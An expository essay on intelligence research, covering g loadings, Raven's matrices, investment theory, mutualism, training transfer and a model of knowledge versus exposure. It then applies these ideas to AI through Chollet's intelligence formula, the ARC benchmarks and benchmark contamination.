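Some of the advantage of knowledge tests comes from which other tests are in the battery. When a battery has several verbal tests and the analyst extracts only one factor, that factor partly reflects verbal ability. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee found that crystallized tests had the highest loadings when a battery contained several of them, but not when it contained only one.

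Gilles Gignac tried to remove this bias in 2006 by allowing for extra correlations within groups of similar tests. The verbal tests' lead shrank but did not disappear, and he concluded that crystallized tests are the best indicators of g, though he acknowledged that the batteries had few fluid tests for comparison. Ashton and Lee then applied his method to two larger batteries and found no difference in how well verbal and reasoning tests measured g.

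A test's g loading also depends on the model, as the Swedish job-training study shows. Valentin Kvist and Gustafsson first fitted a single factor to all 17 tests, then a model with a general factor and additional factors for knowledge, visual ability and speed.

| Test | Single factor | General factor plus three others |
|---|---|---|
| Following written instructions | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Vocabulary (antonyms) | 0.72 | 0.61 |
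| Reading | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Number series, easier version | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Number series, harder version | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Raven's matrices | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Reading and vocabulary load higher than number series on the general factor in the single-factor model, but lower in the four-factor model. The single-factor model fitted the data badly, which is a reason to prefer the four-factor model. But the four-factor model has no separate factor for Gf, because the researchers treated Gf as identical to g. The reasoning tests therefore help to define the general factor directly, which favours them, and neither model gives a neutral ranking.

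### Raven's matrices

Many psychologists regard Raven's Progressive Matrices as the purest test of general ability (g). The standard version has 60 patterned figures to complete. The test is based on Spearman's theory that g is essentially the ability to work out relations between things and apply them to new cases. Because the items contain no words, researchers often use the test alone as a measure of general or fluid ability.

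In the Swedish data, Raven's loaded 0.59 on Gf and also 0.24 on visual ability, so it does not measure reasoning alone. Gf loaded 0.83 on g in the whole sample and visual ability loaded 0.55, and adding the two paths gives Raven's a g loading of

0.83 × 0.59 + 0.55 × 0.24 = 0.62.

The same calculation gives 0.67 and 0.72 for the two number series tests and 0.67 for vocabulary. Even in the four-factor model, which favours reasoning tests, Raven's ranked sixth of the 17 tests. Its loading of 0.65 in that model means the general factor explains about 42% of the variance in its scores.

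The comparison is not quite fair to Raven's. Four of the six tests that the researchers expected to measure mainly Gf involve numbers, so the Gf factor in this battery probably leans towards numerical skill. Raven's might well have a higher loading in a battery with more figure puzzles, but that loading would also depend on the other tests. Someone who treats Raven's scores as g will mistake differences in visual ability, and in skill with this kind of puzzle, for differences in general ability.

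### What g might be

The loadings measure how strongly each test is related to g, but they don't show what g is. Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for the positive manifold, the finding that all ability tests correlate positively with one another. Kyllonen labels these explanations a general factor, bonds and a network.

According to the general factor explanation, a single cause affects performance on every test. David Geary, for example, has proposed that the cause is the efficiency of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Someone whose brain cells have a better energy supply would do a little better at everything. Supporters of this view can explain vocabulary's high loading by arguing that recalling a word is easy but learning and retaining tens of thousands of them is demanding, so vocabulary scores depend heavily on the common cause.

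The idea of bonds comes from Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist who challenged Spearman's interpretation of g. He showed that tests can correlate without any general cause if each test uses a sample of many small mental processes, or bonds, and the samples overlap. Suppose the mind has 100 independent bonds of equal importance. Test A uses 64 of them and Test B uses 36, both chosen at random, so they share about 23 on average (64% of 36). The correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 64 × 36, which is 23 / 48, or 0.48.

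Multiplying √0.64 = 0.8 by √0.36 = 0.6 also gives 0.48. So the correlations are the same as if there were one general factor, with loadings of 0.8 for Test A and 0.6 for Test B. In this account, a high g loading means that a test draws on many processes. Vocabulary would load highly if learning words had used more of these processes than a single kind of puzzle does.

The network explanation is that abilities help one another to develop. A child who reads well learns more arithmetic from a textbook, and a child who reasons well understands more of what they read. Han van der Maas and colleagues turned this idea, called mutualism, into a mathematical model in 2006. A simplified version has two abilities, x and y, and each ends up at its own limit plus a fraction m of the other:

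x = K₁ + m·y
y = K₂ + m·x

Suppose the limits K₁ and K₂ have the same variance across people and are uncorrelated. Then x is proportional to K₁ + m·K₂, and y to K₂ + m·K₁. Each ability depends partly on the other's limit, so the two abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). If m is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38, even though no single general ability causes both. In this account, g is an index of how well a person's abilities have developed together, like an index of share prices, and does not cause anything.

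Kan and colleagues use a similar model to explain why culture-loaded tests have high g loadings. In their model, people who process information well learn more, and this gets them into schools and jobs that teach them still more across many subjects. A society rewards a particular collection of knowledge and skills, so these become strongly correlated.

Twin studies gave some support to this explanation. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences between them. In adults, the heritability of a subtest correlated at 0.40 with its culture load, although under investment theory heritability should be no higher for knowledge tests than for fluid tests. In children the correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Kan and colleagues attribute this pattern to people with certain genes seeking out, or ending up in, environments that teach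 them more, which most twin studies count as a genetic effect. They could not test this explanation against others with their data. They conclude that their model does not need a causal g but does not rule one out.

Sarraf and colleagues recently proposed that there are two general factors. One is a real cause associated with Gf and attention control. The other is a summary of many separate influences on the brain's ability to store knowledge, and it appears mainly in tests of Gc.

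Their evidence is suggestive at best. They found that the crystallized tests formed a denser network of correlations than the fluid tests, but this follows from the loadings in the earlier table. Two tests that each load 0.88 on a factor will correlate at about 0.77, and two that each load 0.67 will correlate at about 0.45, before measurement error lowers both figures. Their genetic analysis depends less on those loadings. They looked for genetic effects that bypass the general factor and found that these were larger for crystallized tests, but by an average of only 0.04 across four data sets, one of which showed no difference.

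All three main explanations can produce the same table of correlations, so factor analysis of that table cannot be used to tell which is correct. Training studies would be more informative. If abilities reinforce one another, teaching someone to read better should eventually improve their other abilities. If a single cause underlies them all, the other abilities need not improve unless the teaching also changes that cause.

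Which explanation is correct matters little when choosing a test. In the data of Caemmerer and colleagues, people who score one standard deviation above average on a typical crystallized test are, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations above average on g, even though the test doesn't require them to solve anything new. A test of broad knowledge is therefore good evidence of general ability in people, provided that the test-takers have had a similar chance to learn what it covers.

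## Why broad knowledge signals learning ability in people

Cattell's investment theory holds that people gain crystallized ability (Gc) by applying fluid ability (Gf) to learning over time. If the theory is right, a large store of knowledge is the result of years of successful learning. That would explain why a vocabulary score is such good evidence of general ability, as well as of what a person remembers.

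### What investment theory claims

Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, explain that Cattell traced the correlation between fluid and crystallized intelligence to each person's history. When a child reasons through an explanation or works out what a new word means, some knowledge remains. Cattell thought the child also needs opportunities to learn, time, interest and a good memory.

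Cattell left open whether ability and investment add together or multiply to produce knowledge. Suppose a bright child has an ability of 3 on some scale and has put no effort into learning history. If the two add, the child's knowledge of history is 3 + 0 = 3, which is absurd for someone who has never come across the subject. If they multiply, it is 3 × 0 = 0. In the multiplying version, according to *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*, fluid ability may be futile unless a person invests it in acquiring knowledge.

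In *On the interpretation of the CHC factor Gc* (2011), Kan and colleagues tested their view that Gc merely summarizes acquired knowledge by fitting the CHC model to a data set from Carroll's collection. Gf and g were statistically indistinguishable, Gc was equivalent to verbal comprehension, and removing both Gc and g did not worsen the model's fit. These results agree with investment theory, but scores from a single occasion cannot show whether reasoning came before knowledge.

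### Following people over time

Researchers measure fluid and crystallized ability at least twice to test which comes first. Investment theory predicts that people who start with higher fluid ability will gain more knowledge between measurements.

In 2004, Ferrer and McArdle published what Sarraf and colleagues call perhaps the most thorough test of the theory. They asked whether people invest fluid ability in crystallized abilities and concluded that "the answer seems to be negative". Kan and colleagues replied in 2011 that other things, such as exposure to information through education, may also contribute to crystallized ability.

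The reply is reasonable, since Cattell had included opportunities to learn. If some pupils get far more teaching than others, the teaching could outweigh the effect of their reasoning. But defenders can also use the reply to explain away almost any negative result, by blaming differences in exposure that nobody measured. It would be more convincing if a study found that fluid ability predicted gains among people with equal measured exposure.

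Other evidence is more favourable. According to *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling*, large studies and meta-analyses clearly support the idea that fluid ability explains differences in what pupils know and how much they gain. Scherrer and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies that followed children and young people for six months to six years and also measured a trait such as curiosity or interest. In most of those that tested whether fluid ability predicts knowledge gains, pupils with higher fluid ability gained more, but in one they gained significantly less. Seven of the studies took place in Germany and one in China.

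Scherrer and colleagues then ran their own study with 341 pupils, about 13 years old on average, at four German grammar schools. The pupils answered 64 questions on 16 fields of knowledge and solved five kinds of figure puzzle, then took both tests again ten months later. Initial fluid ability did not significantly predict gains in knowledge, although the relationship was in the expected direction. An interest in thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, didn't predict them either.

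Two features of the design made an effect hard to find. Pupils' rankings barely changed during the year, with initial and final knowledge correlating at 0.92, because one more year adds little to what a 13-year-old has already learned. Scherrer and colleagues point out that studies with positive results often covered two years or more. The schools were also from the highest of Germany's three tracks, and nearly half the pupils were in classes for the gifted, so their abilities probably varied less than those of the whole age group. However, these pupils had quite similar schooling, so differences in exposure are a less convincing explanation for the result than they would be in a sample of the general population.

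### Does knowledge also help reasoning?

In investment theory, fluid ability influences crystallized ability, but not the reverse. In mutualism, the network explanation of the positive manifold, abilities help one another, so vocabulary should also improve reasoning. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) compared the two theories in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*. They gave a vocabulary test and a matrix reasoning test to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They fitted three models: one in which a single general factor drove both scores, one in which initial reasoning affected the change in vocabulary, and one in which each score affected the change in the other.

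The third model, mutualism, fitted much better. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Kievit and colleagues estimated that mutualism was about 20 million times more likely than either of the other models to be the best of the three.

That figure is reliable only if the models handle change correctly. Two pupils might average 60 and 50 over many vocabulary tests but both score 55 on the day of the study, because the first does worse than usual and the second does better. Next time they will probably score about 60 and 50 again, through regression to the mean, so the first will seem to have gained five points and the second to have lost five, though neither has learned or forgotten a word. The first pupil probably reasons better too, because vocabulary and reasoning correlate. An analyst who compares pupils with equal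 starting scores would therefore find that good reasoners appear to gain more vocabulary, even if nobody's vocabulary had changed.

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, reanalysed the data of Kievit and colleagues with this problem in mind. The original models adjusted for each person's starting score on the ability whose change they predicted. With that adjustment, initial vocabulary had a positive effect of 0.203 on the change in reasoning, in standardised units. But people with larger vocabularies also started with higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.374), and those who started higher in reasoning tended to gain less (−0.602). Putting the two paths together gives

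0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.022,

so overall, people with larger vocabularies gained no more in reasoning than anyone else. The same was true of initial reasoning and gains in vocabulary. Sorjonen and colleagues also ran the models backwards in time. A true effect on gains should then change sign, because a gain seen backwards is a loss, but both effects stayed positive, though weak and not significant.

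Which of the two figures matters depends on why high scorers gained less. If chance alone was responsible, the adjusted effect of 0.203 is spurious. If high scorers were running out of room to improve, a possibility Kievit and colleagues mention, there is a case for adjusting. The average reasoning score in their sample was 29 and the highest was 35, so some people may have been near the top. Two occasions are too few to separate these explanations. The average vocabulary score also rose by less than half a point between the two occasions, compared with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, so there was little growth for either theory to explain.

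The criticism also applies to investment theory. Scherrer and colleagues adjusted for starting scores in the same way, which would tend to exaggerate how much fluid ability helped people gain knowledge, and still found no significant effect. Earlier positive results from such models are open to the same doubt. The dispute continues. Ren and colleagues (2026) followed 160 Chinese primary pupils over three occasions and concluded that fluid ability and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, reinforce each other. A comment on their paper, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes the claim using simulated reanalyses.

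Another test is whether children's skills diverge as they grow, as they should if children invest their general ability in different subjects. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* reports that earlier analyses found little or mixed evidence of this. The paper argues that broad abilities may be too mixed to show the pattern, and that the prediction is clearer for a single subject, such as mathematics, in which some children seek out practice and others don't.

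Direct evidence that fluid ability produces gains in knowledge is therefore weaker than textbooks suggest. The best support is indirect, such as the finding that adults who lose the most fluid ability also gain the least knowledge. But knowledge can still be a sign of learning ability even if Cattell was wrong about fluid ability, as long as some people consistently learn more than others from the same material, whether because they reason better, remember more or already know more.

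### A simple model of ability and exposure

How good a sign knowledge is depends on how much people differ in exposure, the amount and kind of material they have had the chance to learn from. The following model is an illustration, and no one has fitted it to data in this form. It keeps the multiplying version of investment theory:

knowledge = learning ability × exposure

Learning ability here means how much a person learns from a given amount of material. If each subject has its own value, the equation is true by definition. The model is testable only if it assumes that a person's learning ability is roughly the same across subjects, which is one way to interpret the positive manifold.

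Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log knowledge = log ability + log exposure

Let sA be the standard deviation of log ability across people and sE the standard deviation of log exposure. If ability and exposure are independent, their variances add, so the variance of log knowledge is sA² + sE². The covariance of log knowledge with log ability is sA², because only the ability part of knowledge varies with ability. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the correlation between log knowledge and log ability is

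sA² / (sA × √(sA² + sE²)) = sA / √(sA² + sE²).

Only the ratio of the two spreads matters, so we can set sA to 1. If exposure is measured in natural logarithms, someone one standard deviation above the middle has had about 1.6 times the typical exposure when sE is 0.5, and about 20 times when sE is 3.

Able people may also seek out more exposure, or parents and teachers may give it to them. If log ability and log exposure correlate at r, the formula becomes

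(sA + r·sE) / √(sA² + sE² + 2r·sA·sE).

The table gives the correlation between log knowledge and log ability in both cases.

| Spread of log exposure (sE) | Ability and exposure independent | Ability and exposure correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

When exposure varies little, knowledge is an excellent sign of ability. When exposure varies a lot, knowledge mostly reflects exposure, and it remains a fair sign of ability only if abler people get more exposure. If they get less, perhaps because they have to leave school early to work, the correlation between knowledge and ability can turn negative. With sE = 3 and a correlation of −0.5 between ability and exposure, it is −0.19.

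Exposure probably varies modestly among people who grow up in one country at one time. They have the same number of hours in a day, and the law keeps them in school for a similar number of years. Twelve years of school is only 1.2 times as much as ten. They also learn similar material, since, as *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* notes, crystallized ability up to adolescence consists largely of the school curriculum. Reading outside school varies much more, but even keen readers meet many of the same common words as everyone else. A spread of 3 would be very strange within one school system, but not among language models, which can learn from vastly different amounts of text.

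Correlations from ability tests allow a rough check of how well knowledge signals learning ability. In Caemmerer and colleagues' data, Gc loads about 0.81 on g. Suppose g measures learning ability and Gc measures log knowledge. If ability and exposure were independent, a correlation of 0.81 would require exposure to vary about 0.7 times as much as ability. If they correlated at 0.5, exposure could vary about 1.4 times as much as ability. These numbers can't be taken too literally, since nobody knows whether g is learning ability, but they show that the inference can work without equal exposure.

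There is some evidence that able people seek more exposure. In the German study, interest in thinking grew more over the year among pupils with higher fluid ability than among their classmates, though this result depends on the same disputed adjustment. Kan and colleagues explain their twin data in a similar way. Seeking exposure makes knowledge a better predictor of ability but a worse explanation of it. Two people with the same ability may still end up with very different knowledge if only one has access to a library.

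### Why the knowledge has to be broad

Exposure to any one subject depends on accidents, such as a parent's job or a good chemistry teacher. Someone who knows a great deal about horses may be a quick learner or may have grown up on a stud farm. Testing many subjects reduces the effect of such accidents, because few people have had an advantage in all of them.

The model shows this if we split exposure into a general part, such as years of schooling, and a part specific to each subject. Let the general part have a spread of sG and the specific part a spread of sS, and let the specific parts be independent of one another. If we average log knowledge over n subjects, the specific parts partly cancel out, and the average correlates with log ability at

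sA / √(sA² + sG² + sS²/n).

In the table below, sA and sS are both 1.

| Subjects tested | General exposure varies little (sG = 0.5) | General exposure varies greatly (sG = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0.89 | 0.32 |

In the first column, knowledge of one subject is a mediocre sign of ability and knowledge of twenty is a good one. In the second, adding subjects barely helps, because people who know more about one subject have had more exposure to everything. Testing more subjects removes the effect of specialised exposure but not of general exposure, so interpreting a high score across fifty subjects still requires knowing how much the test-taker has had the chance to learn.

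### When the inference fails among people

Inferring ability from knowledge can work well within each of two groups and still fail between them. Suppose sE is 0.5 in both groups, so knowledge correlates with ability at 0.89 within each. The groups are equally able, but the second has had a fifth of the first group's exposure to the language of the test. Its average log knowledge will then be lower by 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. A tester who applied the relationship from the first group would estimate that an average member of the second is about 1.3 standard deviations below average in ability. That estimate would be wrong because the whole difference comes from exposure, and checking the test within either group would not reveal the error.

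This is a problem for schools with many migrant children. *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)* describes the development of a tablet test meant to be fair to children from different cultures who speak different languages. Cattell's culture-fair tests had a similar aim, but even a test without words can't remove differences in how familiar children are with puzzles. Comparisons between generations have a similar problem, because average scores on many ability tests rose through much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect).

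Specialists are another exception. After secondary school, what people know depends increasingly on their studies, work and hobbies. A surgeon who has spent twenty years learning anatomy may know less about geography and literature than a retired teacher. A general knowledge test gives no credit for the anatomy, so it can underestimate how well the surgeon learns. An anatomy test would overestimate it, because the surgeon would have a huge advantage over an equally able engineer.

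In the model, a person's knowledge reflects the ability they had while they were learning. Vocabulary can outlast reasoning, as it did in Hebb's patients, so an old person's vocabulary is good evidence that they used to learn well but weaker evidence that they would learn a new subject well now.

### Does practice on reasoning tasks spread?

If abilities correlate because they share a common process, practising one might improve the rest. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, from far transfer, improvement on tasks that look quite different. Someone who practises memorising lists of digits and gets better at memorising letters shows near transfer. If the same practice helped them learn geometry, that would be far transfer.

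Much of the research has involved training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with better working memory tend to reason better, so it seemed possible that enlarging it would improve reasoning. In the best-known experiment, Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) had healthy young adults practise a task called dual n-back. Participants watch a square move around a screen while hearing a series of letters, and report when the position or the letter matches the one from, say, three steps earlier. When they do well, the number of steps goes up.

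The encyclopedia article *Crystallized intelligence* reports that people who trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days gained more on a matrix test of fluid ability than people who did not train. Nobody retested them months later to see whether the gains lasted.

A gain of this kind has several possible causes. People usually do better on a matrix test the second time, so the experimenter needs a control group that also takes it twice. If the trained group gains four items and the control group gains two, the training seems to have added two items. But the trained group has also spent weeks coming to a laboratory, getting used to difficult tasks on a screen and expecting to improve. If a third group did equally tiring but irrelevant exercises and gained three and a half items, working memory could explain only half an item of the trained group's gain.

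Later researchers used such active controls. *No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement After Working Memory Training* is a randomised, placebo-controlled trial published in 2012. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme then combined the results of many experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis. Trained participants did better on other working-memory tests straight after training, which is near transfer, but they showed no reliable improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with active controls. According to the encyclopedia article *Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory*, the idea that such training improves fluid ability "did not hold under further scrutiny".

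Any single reasoning test is narrow, so even a lasting gain on one matrix test would be weak evidence of improved fluid ability. Someone could improve by learning how such puzzles work without reasoning any better elsewhere. A convincing experiment would show gains on several different kinds of reasoning tests.

The failure of far transfer is consistent with the correlations between subjects. In the model, these correlations come from differences in learning ability between people, and training in one subject increases exposure to that subject without changing learning ability. With the spreads in the first column of the second table, knowledge of any two subjects correlates at 0.56 across people. Yet someone who doubles their exposure to one of them learns twice as much about it and nothing more about the other.

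### When breadth is evidence of transfer

The training results concern only whether practising one task improves performance on others, so they do not rule out a link between broad knowledge and transfer. Transfer in the wider sense also occurs whenever earlier learning helps someone make sense of new material, such as an unfamiliar word. Over many years, someone who often works out new words this way will learn more of them per page than someone who needs a teacher to explain each one. If two people have read the same books, the one with the larger vocabulary has therefore probably transferred more, though the other may have inferred just as many meanings and forgotten them.

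A high score on many tasks is evidence of transfer when the people being compared have had similar exposure, or when the tester knows how their exposure differed. Suppose Ana, who has read widely for thirty years, knows twice as much as a typical adult and has had four times the exposure. Ben, who picks up unfamiliar games quickly, knows 0.8 times as much as a typical adult and has had half the exposure. In the model, Ana's learning ability is 2 / 4 = 0.5 and Ben's is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A tester who saw only their scores and assumed equal exposure would rank Ana far ahead, even though Ben learns about three times as much from the same material.

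Testers rarely know how much material a person has been exposed to, and people have poor memories of what they have read. A more direct way to compare two people's learning ability is to give them the same new material, such as an invented language, and the same amount of time to study it, then test them on sentences that were not in the lesson.

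## The argument that carries the distinction to machines

Among people who have had similar chances to learn, broad knowledge is good evidence of learning ability. The best-known argument that this inference fails for machines is in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet observed that AI researchers used "intelligence" to mean both skill at particular tasks and the ability to learn tasks for which nobody had prepared the system. He matched these with Cattell's crystallized and fluid ability, and argued that researchers who want general AI should measure the ability to learn.

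### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet kept several principles from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. A test should sample a broad ability through many tasks, the test-taker should not know the items in advance, and the results should be reliable and comparable. He dropped the assumption, usually reasonable for people, that test-takers start with much the same innate equipment and have had broadly similar experience. A machine starts with whatever its builders put into it. If they know that a test consists of number series, they can write a program that solves number series, and the score then reflects the builders' ingenuity.

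Chollet therefore treats skill as a product of intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skill. Developers can raise a system's skill without improving this efficiency by building in priors or supplying more experience. Priors are whatever the system has before training, such as a chess program's hand-written rules for judging positions. Chollet's extreme example of supplying experience is a hash table, which stores answers and looks them up. With enough examples, the table will do well at a task without having learned anything that applies elsewhere.

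### The formula

Chollet's formula uses a measure from algorithmic information theory. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s, in some fixed programming language. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input, so it is small if t already contains most of s. A solution to a task is a program, and Sol below stands for the shortest one that reaches the required skill.

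In simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ (p × GD / (P + E))].

The sum runs over the curricula, or training histories, that bring the system to the required skill.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Intelligence of the system over a chosen scope, meaning a set of tasks |
| θ | The level of skill that the system must reach on task T |
| ω | A weight, chosen by the tester, that makes skill on different tasks comparable |
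| p | The probability of a particular curriculum |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: H(Sol \| best solution to the training examples) / H(Sol) |
| P | Priors: [H(Sol) − H(Sol \| system before training)] / H(Sol) |
| E | Experience: the information about Sol that the system receives in training and does not already have, divided by H(Sol) |

Chollet describes GD as the share of the solution that training explains, but the ratio gives the share that training leaves unexplained. If the training examples already reveal the solution, GD is close to 0, and the system gets little credit for finding it. A system scores highly when it reaches the required skill on tasks whose solutions its training did not reveal, starting from few priors and using little experience.

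In this invented example, two systems learn a single task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits and reach a skill of 0.9. System A learns the task from a short curriculum containing 800 bits of relevant information. System B needs 4,800 bits because it absorbs little of what it receives, and information it fails to absorb counts again when repeated. B's long curriculum also covers nearly every case in the final test. With ω and p both set to 1, the formula gives the following results.

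| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached (θ) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.1 / 5.0 = 0.018 |

The two systems would score the same on a benchmark that measures only skill, but the formula gives A 25 times the other system's score. A uses less experience, which accounts for a factor of 5, and generalizes further beyond that experience, which accounts for another factor of 5.

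*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's benchmark, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But efficiency here means the cost of running the systems, which the formula leaves out.

### Can anyone use the formula?

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that H is uncomputable and that no computable function can approximate it to within a fixed error.

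Gurevich also shows that GD depends on the choice of programming language. If every program had to begin with a million blank characters, each H would grow by a million. GD would become 1,000,500 / 1,001,000 for System A and 1,000,100 / 1,001,000 for System B. Both are almost 1, so the difference in how far the two systems generalized would nearly disappear, and A's lead would shrink from a factor of 25 to about 5. One reply is that a tester should fix a sensible language with little built-in knowledge. Gurevich accepts this in principle, but concludes that the approach takes inspiration from the mathematics and doesn't really rest on it.

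The formula is still useful as a list of what a tester needs to know besides the score. Practical tests replace its quantities with things testers can count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a version of Chollet's benchmark made of interactive environments, which measures how many moves a system takes to solve an environment on first contact. Human players can provide a baseline in the same units. But the count covers only experience inside the environment, and a language model may have read about thousands of games before its first move.

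### The argument in premises

Chollet's reasoning, together with the borrowed psychology, gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People show two separable abilities, crystallized and fluid.
2. Crystallized ability corresponds to breadth, and fluid ability to transfer.
3. A developer can buy breadth with data.
4. So a machine's breadth is weak evidence of its transfer.

The evidence for premise 1 is mixed, since fluid ability is hard to tell apart from the general factor, and changes in fluid and crystallized ability go together as people age. A defender can reply that the argument requires only that someone can have a lot of one ability and little of the other, as Hebb's patient R.M. did, even if the two are not independent.

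The premise that people's two abilities are separable supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because breadth is good evidence of transfer in people even if the premise is true. To conclude that breadth is not good evidence of transfer in machines, one must find a relevant difference between machines and people, which premise 3 is meant to supply.

### Four cases that test the mapping

Premise 2 identifies two ideas from psychology with two ideas about performance, and some cases fit the identification badly.

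Suppose engineers fill a lookup table with questions and answers for a thousand tasks, from tax law to organic chemistry. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version in 1981, a machine that seems intelligent because it stores a reply to every input. The table has great breadth if it is tested on the stored questions, but it has no crystallized ability, because it never learned anything and cannot apply what it stores. A person who has learned to add can add two numbers they have never added before, but a table of every sum of two whole numbers below 113 needs 12,769 entries and still has no answer for 113 + 1. Crystallized ability therefore includes some transfer, at least to new cases of a familiar task. A tester can partly repair the mapping between breadth and crystallized ability by counting a task as mastered only when the system answers new questions of that type, and the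 table would then lose nearly all its breadth.

The second case is Carla, a specialist who has played card games since childhood. She learns any new one in ten minutes but is slow with unfamiliar puzzles and languages. Her transfer within card games is excellent, though her fluid ability may be average. She benefits from specific knowledge, such as how to keep track of the cards already played and guess what a partner holds. This knowledge counts towards transfer but not towards fluid ability. In Chollet's formula, the score depends on the scope of tasks, so Carla scores highly when the scope is card games and lower when it is wider. A transfer score is therefore incomplete until the tester names the range of tasks.

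A newborn has almost no breadth and little past learning to transfer, and would fail every test of fluid ability, yet will learn to speak within a few years. Chollet's definition could rate the newborn highly because it concerns what a learner gains from experience over time, while a fluid test measures what someone can work out now. The mixed evidence for investment theory leaves the link between these two quantities uncertain even in older children.

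When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant asked what real phenomenon the model corresponds to. He added that some abilities, such as those IQ tests measure, seem inseparable from intelligence. If Chollet's definition describes learning efficiency and IQ tests mostly measure reasoning in one sitting, evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

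Newborns also have priors. Psychologists have found evidence that people are born with, or quickly develop, basic systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. One can compare a language model's pretraining either to the evolution that produced these systems or to a childhood spent reading. The choice makes little difference in the formula, because priors and experience are added in the denominator.

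The last case is a language model with web search. It can answer questions on almost anything published, so its breadth is vast. But searching leaves the model's parameters unchanged, just as a person doesn't gain crystallized ability by entering a library. Whether the model has the knowledge depends on whether the tester counts the web as part of the system. Search also makes transfer difficult to judge. A model that reads an unfamiliar program's manual and then uses the program correctly has coped with something new, but a model that finds a page with the finished answer has copied it. A question that tests transfer can become a test of copying once someone posts the solution.

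The mapping is therefore a rough guide, and it works best for a learner tested on fresh questions, without outside help, over a stated range of tasks. *FAC²E* (2024) avoids the mapping by dividing each answer into steps. It prompts a language model to write a crystallized step, which recalls relevant knowledge, and a fluid step, which applies that knowledge to the problem, and then scores each step. A developer can then see where an answer went wrong. But the model may have seen the same application many times in training, so a step labeled "fluid" may still be recall.

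### New to whom?

To measure transfer, a tester has to decide which tasks are new. Chollet distinguishes system-centric novelty, where the system has not encountered a situation, from developer-aware novelty, where its developer has not encountered it either.

The difference matters when an engineer writes a program that solves sliding-tile puzzles. The program has had no training, so every puzzle is new to it, and it generalizes perfectly in the system-centric sense. But solving the puzzles doesn't count as generalization in the developer-aware sense, because the engineer knew about them and built in the method. The same applies to a child whose tutor has studied the entrance exam and taught the tricks for each type of question.

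A still stricter standard would count only tasks that are new to everyone. This would exclude some good tests, since Ben's card game may be new to him even if millions of people play it. It would also admit poor ones, such as multiplying two seven-digit numbers. Nobody has ever multiplied most of the roughly 81 trillion possible pairs, but a pocket calculator can multiply any of them. A better standard is how much of the method is new, which is roughly what generalization difficulty is meant to express.

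Even the system-centric sense is difficult to apply to language models, because developers rarely know everything in the training text, which is far more than any person could read. A question may be new to the developers but familiar to the model, which is the opposite of the problem Chollet's second sense was designed for. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes one way to check whether a model has seen a question before. Researchers hide an answer option from a question in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and ask the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models reproduce the hidden option far more often than chance would predict, which suggests that they have seen the questions before.

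Testers can also grade tasks by how much relevant material the system could have seen. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) takes this approach, comparing play in well-known positions, where a model can draw on what it has memorized, with play in unfamiliar ones. Grading is more informative than dividing tasks into old and new, because an unfamiliar chess position still shares its rules and many of its patterns with familiar ones.

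A whole type of task can also stop being new. *ARC-AGI Series*, published by the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmark, ARC Prize, presents the benchmark as a measure of fluid intelligence and equates intelligence with learning skills efficiently on unknown tasks. Some of the puzzles are kept private so that systems won't have seen them before. But developers can tell from the public puzzles what kind of problem to expect, and can train a model on thousands of similar ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that a definition built around one class of abstraction puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. Raven's matrices have a similar weakness when used to test people.

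### What data can buy

Premise 3 is the easiest to accept when read literally. More training text covers more subjects, so a model that learns from it can do more tasks. It is harder to tell whether more data improves only breadth. If it also improves transfer, a model's breadth may be evidence that the model has received enough data to develop both.

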